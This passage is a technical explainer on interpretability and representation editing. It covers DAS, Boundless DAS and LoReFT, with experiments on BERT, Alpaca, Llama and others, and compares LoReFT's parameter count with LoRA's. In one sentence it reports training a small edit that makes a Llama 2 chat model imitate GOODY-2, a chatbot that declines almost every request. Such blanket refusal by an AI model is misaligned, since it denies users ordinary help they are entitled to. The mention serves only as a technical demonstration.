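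The researcher also has to choose the subspace's location and size, and each combination needs its own training run. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS needs a manual search over the number of dimensions. A subspace with too few dimensions may not hold the variable, and one with too many may also carry over other information from the source. Boundless DAS, a later version that Laird (2024) describes in *Distributed Alignment Search*, learns the size together with the rotation. *HyperDAS* trains a second network to choose the token position. To avoid fitting a rotation at every candidate location, *PLOT* (2026) first matches the effects of intervening on the algorithm's variables with the effects of intervening at different places in the network.

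Swapping a large learned subspace can still fail to produce the predicted answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in two versions of a language model as they added four-digit numbers. The learned subspaces spanned about half of the state's 4,096 dimensions. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The carry may not lie in a linear subspace at the chosen position, or the search may have failed to find the right subspace, since it had only 1,024 training pairs to fit a rotation with more than eight million free parameters.

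### Equality in a small network

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is

(w = x) = (y = z)

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so AABB and ABCD are true and ABCC is false. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) describes a network for this task that applies the same equality-testing weights three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. Geiger and colleagues instead trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers, whose design does not force it to compare the pairs separately. Each object is a random vector, and the network was correct on every test input, all of which used vectors that were not in the training data.

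They compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes both equalities, w = x and y = z, and then compares the results. The second computes only w = x as an intermediate variable and does the rest in a single step. The third stores the identity of w and leaves all the comparisons to the final step.

A swap can show whether the network uses w = x. Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* uses BBCD as the base and ABCC as the source. The algorithm returns "false" for both, because each has one matching pair and one that doesn't match. Copying the source's value for w = x, which is false, into the base gives two false equalities, so the algorithm returns "true". Copying the final answer from either input would give "false" instead.

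The same tutorial builds a network by hand that passes this test without a rotation. Its first layer computes the positive and negative parts of w − x in four neurons and those of y − z in another four. If w equals x, the first four neurons are all zero. Swapping either group of four, or both, gave the predicted answer in all 2,048 test examples. The trained network might do something similar, but with the two differences spread across all its neurons.

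The first three rows below show DAS results for a trained network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer, using eight dimensions per variable. The baseline rows give one score per layer for the whole experiment, which also included a network with 32 neurons per layer. Guessing scores about 0.50.

| Search method and algorithm | IIA, layer 1 | IIA, layer 2 | IIA, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
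| DAS, left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| DAS, identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Brute-force search over neurons, both equalities | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Closest neuron-aligned map, both equalities | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The first layer therefore behaves as if it holds both equalities, but not in separate groups of neurons. The "closest neuron-aligned map" pairs each axis of the learned rotation with a single neuron, starting with the largest entry in the rotation matrix. Swapping those neurons instead of the rotated axes gives a lower score, which shows how much the result depends on mixing across neurons.

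The brute-force search tried only windows of adjacent neurons, which probably explains why it did worse than the neuron-aligned map. Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying every set of 16 neurons out of 32 would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds.

By the third layer, DAS can no longer swap the equalities. The network may already have combined them into its answer, which would make it impossible to change one without the other. But the low score shows only that the search found no linear swap that works.

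These scores come from the pairs used for training and are the best of three runs, so they could be too high. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1.28 million training examples and tested on separate ones. With linear maps, the scores for both equality algorithms again fell sharply in the third layer, while the score for the identity of the first object again stayed near 50%. DAS also did not score above chance in small networks with random weights, but it did in much wider ones.

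Some scores in the table also appear to be too low. The training examples for "both equalities" include some that swap only the left one, so a subspace that gives the right output on almost all of them should also score close to 1.00 for "left equality only". DAS reached only 0.90, so it probably missed a better subspace that it had found in the "both equalities" experiment. In the third layer, brute force scored 0.57 for left equality, while DAS scored at most 0.50, even though a group of neurons is a special case of a rotated subspace. An IIA from DAS is therefore better treated as a lower bound on what the best rotation could achieve on the same pairs.

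### Entailment and negation in BERT

The second experiment returned to the inference task from *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020). The two sentences in each example differ in one word, and a negation can reverse the relation between them. In the 2020 paper, Geiger, Richardson and Potts had copied whole vectors at one position in BERT's third layer. They tried every pair of the 2,678 examples in their dataset, MoNLI, for a total of about seven million swaps. The largest set they found in which every swap matched the algorithm had 98 examples. They noted that whole vectors might be too coarse a unit, and that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs.

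For the DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it classified every test example correctly. They then looked for the variables in its state at the first token, a marker that BERT uses to make its classification. The main algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. One alternative has only the entailment variable, and another stores the identity of one of the words. The table gives IIA on the training examples, again for the best of three runs.

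| Algorithm | Dimensions per variable | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment and negation | 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Entailment and negation | 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Entailment and negation | 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Entailment only | 256 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 256 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

At layer 9, DAS swapped entailment and negation separately with perfect accuracy, using 256 dimensions for each. The closest neuron-aligned map scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing. The DAS result is a much stronger match than the one from 2020, but the rotation isn't the only difference between the experiments. The DAS experiment also used a different token and a later layer, and it trained for the effect it measured.

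The perfect alignment uses 512 of the state's 768 dimensions for two yes-or-no variables. Using only 64 dimensions per variable still scored 0.96, so much of that space may be unnecessary, or may encode something more detailed than a yes or no. The word-identity algorithm also scored 0.96. In the equality experiment, the comparable alternative algorithm stayed close to chance, so the perfect score there was much clearer evidence for one kind of variable.

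### Looking for variables inside a variable

If the 256 dimensions for entailment hold the identities of the two words, copying both words from the source also copies the relation between them, so every swap that tests the relation will succeed. The same thing happened with addition in GPT-2 small, where a subspace that held three separate numbers appeared to hold their sum.

To check for this, Geiger and colleagues freeze the first rotation and learn a second one inside the subspace it found. If R holds the r directions of the original subspace, the second step learns a matrix S with r/2 perpendicular rows, each r numbers long. The combined matrix SR picks out a smaller subspace within the first, and its rows are again orthonormal, because (SR)(SR)ᵀ = S(RRᵀ)Sᵀ = SSᵀ = I. The edit becomes

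h′ = h + (SR)ᵀ(SRs₁ − SRh)

which leaves the other half of the original subspace as it was in the base. Training uses the same loss, with answers from the algorithm that stores the identity of a word or object.

In BERT, swapping the smaller subspace matched the word-identity algorithm with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the apparent entailment variable is a "data structure" that holds the two words. In the equality network, the same test gave an IIA of 0.50 to 0.51. They inferred that the network represents whether two objects are equal without keeping the objects themselves in that subspace.

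The conclusion about BERT depends on the choice of sources. For example, if the base pair is "mammal" and "animal", without negation, and the source pair is "poodle" and "dog", the first word entails the second in both pairs. Copying only the second word from the source gives "mammal" and "dog", and "mammal" does not entail "dog", so the answer should change. Copying only the relation would leave the answer unchanged, so this swap would distinguish a subspace that holds a word from one that holds the relation.

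But Geiger and colleagues seem to have constructed their sources differently. To avoid unclear pairs such as "car" and "tree", they picked a new word more general or more specific than the first word of the base, and apparently placed it in a new sentence pair with that same first word. In the example, the source would be "mammal" and "dog". The source would then already have the relation that the algorithm predicts after the swap, so a subspace that held only the relation would also pass. If all the sources were like this, the score of 0.97 to 0.98 would not show that the variable splits into words, and the 0.96 for word identity in the previous table would have the same problem.

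The equality result does not depend on such a choice, but it rests on DAS failing to find a subspace, and DAS can miss subspaces that exist. Sutter and colleagues have other evidence for the result. They ran 1.28 million random inputs through their own trained network and found no two with the same hidden state, so the state as a whole still distinguishes the objects. But the first layer brings inputs with the same two equality values much closer together. Before that layer, the smallest distance between two inputs that share both values was about half the smallest distance between two that don't (0.085 against 0.16). After it, the smallest distance was about a twentieth as large (0.0006 against 0.011). The network seems to keep some information about the individual objects while making the equalities far more prominent.

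Wu writes in *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction* that if training finds a rotation with the predicted effects, "we claim there is an alignment". That claim is compatible with either account of BERT, because a perfect score means only that, on the tested inputs, replacing the whole subspace has the same effect on the answer as replacing the variable. The subspace could hold the variable itself or the parts needed to compute it. The two accounts differ on where BERT compares the words. If the subspace at layer 9 holds their relation, BERT has compared them by then, but if it holds only the two words, the comparison takes place in the last three layers.

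## What learned swaps have found inside language models

The evidence from learned swaps is strongest when researchers compare rival algorithms and then test the learned subspace on inputs unlike its training inputs. Studies of how language models handle price brackets, months of the year and pronouns have come closest to this standard.

### Price brackets in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They gave Alpaca two prices and an amount, and told it to say "yes" if the amount was between the prices and "no" otherwise. For example, if the prices are $1.30 and $8.55, the right answer is "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time.

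They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The table lists the highest IIA at any site and the approximate score when a random rotation replaces the learned one.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | Highest IIA | IIA, random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | The same, plus whether the amount is below the upper price | 0.86 | 0.50 |
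| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two prices | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A swap can distinguish these algorithms when, for example, the base has a bracket of $2.50 to $7.50 and an amount of $1.50, and the source has a bracket of $3.50 to $8.50 and an amount of $9.50. The answer to both is "no". Copying the result of the lower-price check from the source into the base should produce "yes", because the source's amount is above its lower price and the base's amount is already below its upper price. Copying the source's bracket should still produce "no", because $1.50 is outside it. Copying the source's midpoint of $6.00 should also produce "no", because $1.50 is $4.50 away from it and half the width of the base's bracket is only $2.50.

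Alpaca's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, too many to try every subspace size in turn. Wu and colleagues therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each variable a stretch of the rotated coordinates, from a to b, and swaps coordinate k by a fraction

mₖ = σ((k − a)/β) × σ((b − k)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The edited coordinate is (1 − mₖ) times the base's value plus mₖ times the source's. Suppose a is 0 and b is 400. At β = 50, the swap takes 73% of coordinate 350 from the source and 27% of coordinate 450. At β = 0.1, it takes all of the first and none of the second.

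The edge has to be gradual because moving a sharp edge slightly usually changes no coordinates, so the gradient would usually be zero. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, and for evaluation the method rounds every fraction to 0 or 1. Each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the dimensions in successful runs, while in unsuccessful runs the stretch shrank to zero dimensions.

Wu and colleagues searched seven layers at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They trained on 20,000 examples per run, tested on 1,000 others and reported the best of three runs. The two boundary algorithms fitted about as well as could be expected, since Alpaca gets 15% of the answers wrong and the algorithms get none wrong. Their scores were high around layer 10 at a token or two after the amount, fell at the next few tokens, and rose again in later layers at the last token. Wu and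 colleagues infer that Alpaca makes the comparisons early and later copies the results to the position where it answers.

The low scores for the other two algorithms are evidence against them only at these sites, which all come after the bracket in the prompt. If Alpaca computed the midpoint while processing the bracket, and several later tokens retrieved it from there, a swap at one later token could have missed it.

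The learned subspaces also worked on changed prompts. Wu and colleagues trained a left-boundary subspace with the bracket fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it with $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 with the first bracket and 0.95 with the second. The subspace therefore seems to hold the result of comparing the amount with whatever lower price the prompt gives, since a subspace that recorded only whether the amount was above $5.49 would have failed on the second bracket.

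With both boundaries, irrelevant opening sentences such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights" lowered IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" had the same small effect. This second test is more informative because the rotation was trained to make "yes" or "no" more likely, and a subspace that did only that would not have worked with the new answer words. However, the swaps got worse in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca is probably already preparing a particular word.

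On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca answers wrongly, the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.71. Wu and colleagues compare this with a task accuracy of zero and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the answer. Zero seems too low a baseline, though, because the model's output after a swap on a yes-or-no question can match the predicted answer by chance.

A test on an untrained network shows why the changed prompts matter. When Wu and colleagues trained rotations on the first layer of a LLaMA with random weights, IIA reached 0.69 at some tokens, close to the 0.66 expected from always giving the more common answer. They could also make this network produce "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". Training a rotation can therefore create some control over the output of a network that has learned nothing. But on the changed prompts, the untrained network's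 IIA fell to zero.

### Months and base-10 addition in Llama

A wrong subspace can often pass a test that has only two possible answers, but questions such as "What month is six months after August?" have twelve. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a later model from Meta, answers these and similar questions about weekdays and hours.

Language models arrange the months in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, presented evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which month is six months after August. On that account, a model would start at August and go halfway round the circle to February. A model could also answer without the circle, by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

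Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. With "two months after April" as the base and "six months after October" as the source, swapping the starting month should give December. Swapping the number should give October, and swapping the result should give April. They searched the last token at every layer, before and after the MLP, using subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on another 512, using only prompts that Llama answers correctly. These are the test scores at layer 18:

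| Task | IIA, starting value, before the MLP (%) | IIA, number added, before the MLP (%) | IIA, result, after the MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points after the MLP. DAS had therefore located the step that combines the two inputs, which was in the same place for every task. But it separated the two numbers much less well in ordinary addition.

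These swaps can't distinguish between the two accounts, because a subspace that holds 14 and one that holds February would both lead Llama to answer "February". Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped states between tasks, using the combined DAS subspaces for the two results. If the state for "six months after August" holds 14, copying it into an addition prompt should make Llama answer 14, whatever numbers the prompt contains. In more than 60% of cases, Llama gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, yet they led to different numbers, which would not have happened if the subspace had held only the month.

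Swaps in the other direction also worked. Copying the state for "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February". Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks. On the months task, they did so about as often as Llama correctly answers comparable questions without a swap.

Llama's mistakes are further evidence for addition. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was higher. Passing December should make no difference to a model that moves around a circle. Even when Llama named the wrong month, swapping its state into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of the errors seem to arise when it converts the sum to a month.

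Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months at the token for the starting month. At the last token, however, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP that combines the inputs. This is evidence against the model computing the result on the circle, but it does not show what Mistral 7B does.

To find out how the addition works, Feucht and colleagues drew on earlier research showing that language models represent numbers partly by their remainders, each as a position on a circle. For example, 14 is at position 0 on the circle for 2 and position 4 on the circles for 5 and 10. A model can add two numbers on each circle separately, and the results together identify the sum. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to find these circles in addition prompts and found the same circles in the questions about months, weekdays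 and hours. They then moved the hidden state to the positions for a chosen sum. On average this shifted the answer to the matching month, but it largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

The edit also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. For this reason, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The swaps between tasks are better evidence because they insert values that Llama itself produced.

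Feucht and colleagues also used DAS to help identify the neurons involved. They picked out 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, whose output overlapped most with the DAS subspace for sums. Deleting them cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition and from 81% to 37% on month questions that add up to twelve months. Deleting all the other neurons in that MLP left accuracy at 86% and 78%. Deleting the 28 neurons also lowered accuracy on reworded prompts, from 51% to 34% on questions about the month of someone's birthday. These tests on new wording used deletions, so they do not show whether the DAS subspaces would carry over.

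Weekdays fit the account less well. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday states into addition prompts, the answers were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. But steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and acknowledge that this part is messy.

### Several ways to choose a pronoun

A correct answer could not show which algorithm a model used for price brackets or months, but rival mechanisms for choosing pronouns can predict different answers to the same question. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues gave models short texts in which, for example, a technician is "they" and a customer in the next sentence is "she", then had them choose the pronoun for the technician. Adding one irrelevant sentence, like the one about the customer,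 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 83% to 51%.

They tested three mechanisms. Group binding stores the occupation together with its stated pronoun and gives "they". Recency repeats the last pronoun and gives "she". Stereotype uses the pronoun the model associates with the occupation, which is "he" for a technician in most of the models. The table gives the best IIA that Boundless DAS reached across every second layer. Guessing among three pronouns would score about 0.33.

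| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Two mechanisms can both score well here because they often predict the same pronoun. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three more sets of sentence pairs, each meant to isolate one mechanism, and tested every learned rotation on all of them. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99, 0.12 and 0.00 on the three sets, the group-binding rotation scored 0.26, 0.51 and 0.44, and the stereotype rotation scored 0.14, 0.70 and 0.70. In most of the models, the group-binding and stereotype rotations did well or badly on the same pairs. These results are fairly good evidence for a separate recency subspace, but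 they do not support Trinley and colleagues' conclusion that all three subspaces are separable.

The choice of sources is also a problem. In all three of the paper's example pairs, the pronoun expected after swapping group binding is also the correct answer for the source. A subspace that held only the model's chosen pronoun would therefore pass the test too, regardless of how the model chose it.

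Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had dealt with this difficulty in a related task. Their base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the whole state at the last token from the source to the base, without training anything. The model should then output "jam" if it looks up the second pair, "ale" if it looks up Ann, and "pie" if it follows a direct pointer to the source's answer. Copying a finished answer would also produce "pie", so they ran a separate test for the pointer.

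Trinley and colleagues borrowed their next step from this work, combining the mechanisms in a mixture model that scores each pronoun by adding up the weights of the mechanisms that predict it. They fitted it to the probabilities that ten language models gave each pronoun after whole-state patching. The predicted and actual distributions had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. They describe this as explaining 91 to 99.5% of the models' behavior. But single mechanisms alone scored between 0.70 and 0.99, so a high similarity is weak evidence that a model uses all three. Dropping group binding made little difference in most models and improved the fit in OLMo-2-13B, even though DAS had found a subspace for group binding in every model where they ran it.

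Trinley and colleagues also needed other methods to find out which components copy the pronouns. They deleted the attention heads (the parts of an attention block that move information between tokens) that seemed to copy an occupation together with its pronoun. Deleting 11 of these heads cut OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on 50 held-out texts from 94% to 16%, while deleting 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the targeted heads lowered accuracy no more than deleting random ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting a single head that seemed to repeat recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that the two kinds of copying compete.

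### Where the algorithms come from and how far they apply

DAS did not discover any of these algorithms. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms and note that they can find only the structures they think to test. According to Goodfire's article, the researchers would not have discovered Llama's addition mechanism without earlier work on how models represent numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applied DAS to variables that a separate analysis had identified. A plausible algorithm can still score poorly. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the search for a carry digit scored at most 9.4%, even on the pairs used to select the subspace.

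All these studies use inputs built from templates, and researchers often choose the range in which the model performs well. Wu and colleagues used only brackets between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many errors on others. Llama's accuracy on months fell from 81% to 19% when the question asked when a pregnant woman would give birth, so base-10 addition explains little of what it gets right or wrong there. A mechanism can also become less important as inputs get longer. Earlier studies of lists with two or three groups of linked items had supported lookup by position, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle of a list of 20 groups of three items. Their own mixture of three mechanisms, however, carried over to much longer, more open-ended text.

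Each learned swap also covers only one layer and one token position. A rotation over ten of Alpaca's token positions together would have about 1.6 billion entries, too many for the hardware that Wu and colleagues used. They inferred that the results of the price comparisons move to the last token, but did not trace how. Feucht and colleagues explain how Llama gets 14 from August and six, but not how it turns 14 into February, where it seems to make many of its mistakes.

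## LoReFT: learning an edit that makes the model do a task

LoReFT learns the same kind of edit as DAS, but uses it to make a model do a task. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the unedited model relied on the subspace being edited.

The *ReFT* researchers, several of whom had developed DAS, reasoned that if swapping a few coordinates can predictably change a model's answer, a trained edit of the same form might produce whatever answers a user wants. They also hoped to show that interpretability research could directly improve models, which they thought it often struggled to do. They compared LoReFT mainly with methods that make small changes to a model's weights, especially LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

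Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that editing hidden states is a way of adapting a model, like finetuning or prompting, and that researchers should judge it by the same criteria, including how well the change generalizes, how little else it disturbs and how easily a user can undo it. On this view, roughly linear structure is enough if the edits reliably change behavior, even if the linear representation hypothesis doesn't hold for every concept.

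### From a swap to a learned value

The interchange intervention in DAS is h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh), where s is the hidden state on a source input. In an experiment on price brackets or months, researchers can construct a source input that has the value they want to insert, but for most practical tasks they can't. To correct a wrong answer to a commonsense question, for example, they would need a second question whose hidden state contains what the first one's lacks, and nobody knows how to write such a question.

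But the swap uses only r numbers from the source, the coordinates Rs. LoReFT drops the source and trains a linear function of the current state to supply those numbers instead. Putting Wh + b in place of Rs gives

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

If h has d numbers, then R and W are r × d matrices and b has r numbers. The rows of R are orthonormal, as in DAS.

Steering is the special case W = R, and deletion is the case in which W and b are both zero. If only W is zero, the edit sets the coordinates to b on every input.

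LoReFT drops the source, so the values it inserts no longer have to come from a real run. Some vector s always has the coordinates Wh + b, but there may be no input for which the model produces it. That would weaken a claim about what the subspace represents in the network. If the goal is to control the model, it matters only if the later layers respond badly to the inserted values.

The *ReFT* researchers also tested a simpler version, DiReFT, which drops both the orthogonality and the subtraction:

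h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

It trains faster, because keeping the rows of R orthonormal takes extra computation at every step.

### What training optimises, and where the edit goes

Training changes only R, W and b. When the task calls for a written answer, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th token of the desired answer, and p is the probability that the edited model gives it. The model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, even if it would have chosen others.

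This is the same kind of loss as in DAS, but the target is the answer in the training data instead of an algorithm's output, so a low loss isn't evidence that the model implements any particular algorithm. For classification with an encoder such as RoBERTa, the researchers also trained a small classifier on the final state of the first token. They left this classifier out of their parameter counts.

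The user still has to choose the layers and token positions. LoReFT edits the first few and last few tokens of the prompt and none of the tokens the model generates. For instruction following, the best settings the researchers tried were to edit the first five and last five prompt tokens at layers 3, 9, 18 and 24 of a 32-layer model. These edits influence the whole answer because the attention blocks in later layers read from the edited prompt states each time the model generates a token.

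Because LoReFT edits a fixed number of tokens, the computation it adds does not grow with the length of the prompt. In one test on LLaMA-7B, editing the last prompt token at ten layers with rank 8 added about 0.05 seconds to the time taken to generate 256 tokens.

Positions in the same layer can share one set of R, W and b, which saves parameters and sometimes improves results. The researchers found that editing several positions always worked better than editing one, although editing too many slowed training. They found that a higher rank often didn't help, and they recommend starting with a low rank, such as 4.

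### Where the parameter saving comes from

R and W have rd entries each and b has r, so one edit has 2rd + r parameters. With d = 4,096 and r = 4, that is 32,772. *ReFT* used an edit of this size to make a Llama 2 chat model imitate GOODY-2, a chatbot that declines to answer almost anything. Training the edit took five examples and under 30 seconds.

LoRA leaves a weight matrix M frozen and adds a trained product BA to it. If M is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, so LoRA trains 2rd parameters, or 32,768 when d is 4,096 and the rank r is 4. LoReFT therefore has four more parameters than LoRA at a single site.

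Even so, LoReFT had 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA in the 2024 experiments, because it made changes in fewer places and sometimes at a lower rank. *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at rank 4 on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, LoRA has 2.1 million trainable parameters and a single LoReFT edit has about 32,800. This ratio of 64 is what one would expect if LoRA changes two square matrices in each of the model's 32 layers and LoReFT edits the state at just one layer.

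The ratio is smaller when LoReFT edits every layer. In the commonsense experiments on LLaMA-7B, LoReFT's parameters came to 0.031% of the model's. This matches one rank-8 edit in each of the 32 layers, shared between positions, which takes 2.1 million parameters in total. The LoRA baseline had 0.826%, about 27 times as many. The figure of 65 comes from a version of LoReFT for instruction following, in which the researchers halved the rank.

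### The results of 2024

*ReFT* tests LoReFT on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and on two sizes of RoBERTa, and takes most of the baseline scores from earlier papers. The table shows average scores, and its last column is LoRA's parameter count divided by LoReFT's.

| Task and model | LoRA | Best other baseline | DiReFT | LoReFT | Parameter ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 78.1 (DoRA) | 79.0 | 80.2 | 27 |
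| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 81.5 (DoRA, adapters) | 82.2 | 83.3 | 27 |
| Commonsense, Llama-2 7B | 77.6 | 80.5 (DoRA) | 80.9 | 81.8 | 27 |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 85.2 (DoRA) | 85.4 | 86.6 | 27 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 46.4 (adapters) | 40.6 | 42.6 | 27 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 50.2 (adapters) | 48.0 | 49.6 | 27 |
| Instruction following, Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 81.7 (RED) | 84.9 | 85.6 | 32 |
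| GLUE, RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 85.6 (full finetuning) | 83.2 | 84.2 | 16 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.6 (full finetuning) | 87.4 | 88.2 | 16 |

DoRA is a variant of LoRA. Adapters are small trained networks inserted into the model, and RED rescales and shifts every number in the hidden states. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

LoReFT's clearest success was in commonsense reasoning, where it had the highest average score on all four models, but its lead varied by dataset. On LLaMA-7B, about half of its advantage over DoRA came from one of the eight datasets, HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage (93.1 against 84.8). DoRA was ahead on OBQA, a set of science questions (81.0 against 78.9). LoReFT trained for six epochs, or passes through the data, and DoRA for three, but the extra training made little difference. After three epochs, LoReFT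 still averaged 79.5 on LLaMA-7B.

LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic word problems. The gap was widest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. With LLaMA-7B, LoReFT solved 26.0% of them and LoRA solved 37.5%; with LLaMA-13B, the scores were 38.1% and 47.5%. LoReFT scored higher than LoRA on AQuA, but those questions have five options and every method scored between 14% and 24%, so none did much better than guessing.

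The researchers suggest that an edit to the prompt's hidden states loses its effect over a long chain of reasoning. But answers in the instruction-following test are often long too, and LoReFT beat both LoRA and full finetuning there. Perhaps a few edited states are enough to set an answer's style and format, while arithmetic also requires the right number at every step.

The instruction-following score is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. LoReFT scored 81.9% after training on about 1,000 examples, one sixty-fourth of the data, while full finetuning on all the data scored 80.9%. This is striking for such a small edit, but the result comes from one benchmark and one automated judge.

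LoReFT and LoRA scored about the same on GLUE. With RoBERTa-base, LoReFT scored 3 to 3.5 points lower than LoRA on MNLI and QQP, which have large datasets. It scored 3.7 points higher on RTE, a small dataset where scores vary by about three points between runs.

VeRA, a variant of LoRA, also did well with about as few parameters as LoReFT. On RoBERTa-large, VeRA trained a number of parameters equal to 0.017% of the model's total, compared with 0.014% for LoReFT. VeRA scored 87.8 on six GLUE tasks, and LoReFT scored 88.0.

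### How much the exact formula matters

The *ReFT* researchers also removed parts of the formula and repeated the arithmetic tests. These are the average scores:

| Edit | Description | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀb | Adds a fixed vector | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | Sets the coordinates to fixed values | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | No subtraction | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | No orthogonality | 42.4 | 49.0 |
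| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | Neither (DiReFT) | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Letting the new values depend on the state improved the score by 5.5 points on the smaller model and 2.2 on the larger one. Removing only the orthogonality constraint or only the subtraction changed the score by at most 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. DiReFT scored a little lower, but it used different training settings, so the formula may not be the cause.

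The small differences are unsurprising, because the last four formulas can express exactly the same edits. Collecting the terms in h turns LoReFT into

h′ = h + Rᵀ((W − R)h + b)

Without the subtraction, training can learn W − R in place of W and get the same edit. Orthogonality doesn't restrict the possible edits either. Any W₂ᵀ equals RᵀT for some R with orthonormal rows and some r × r matrix T, so W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) = Rᵀ(TW₁h + Tb), which is an edit with orthonormal directions. The formulas can therefore express the same edits, though they may differ in how easily training finds a good one.

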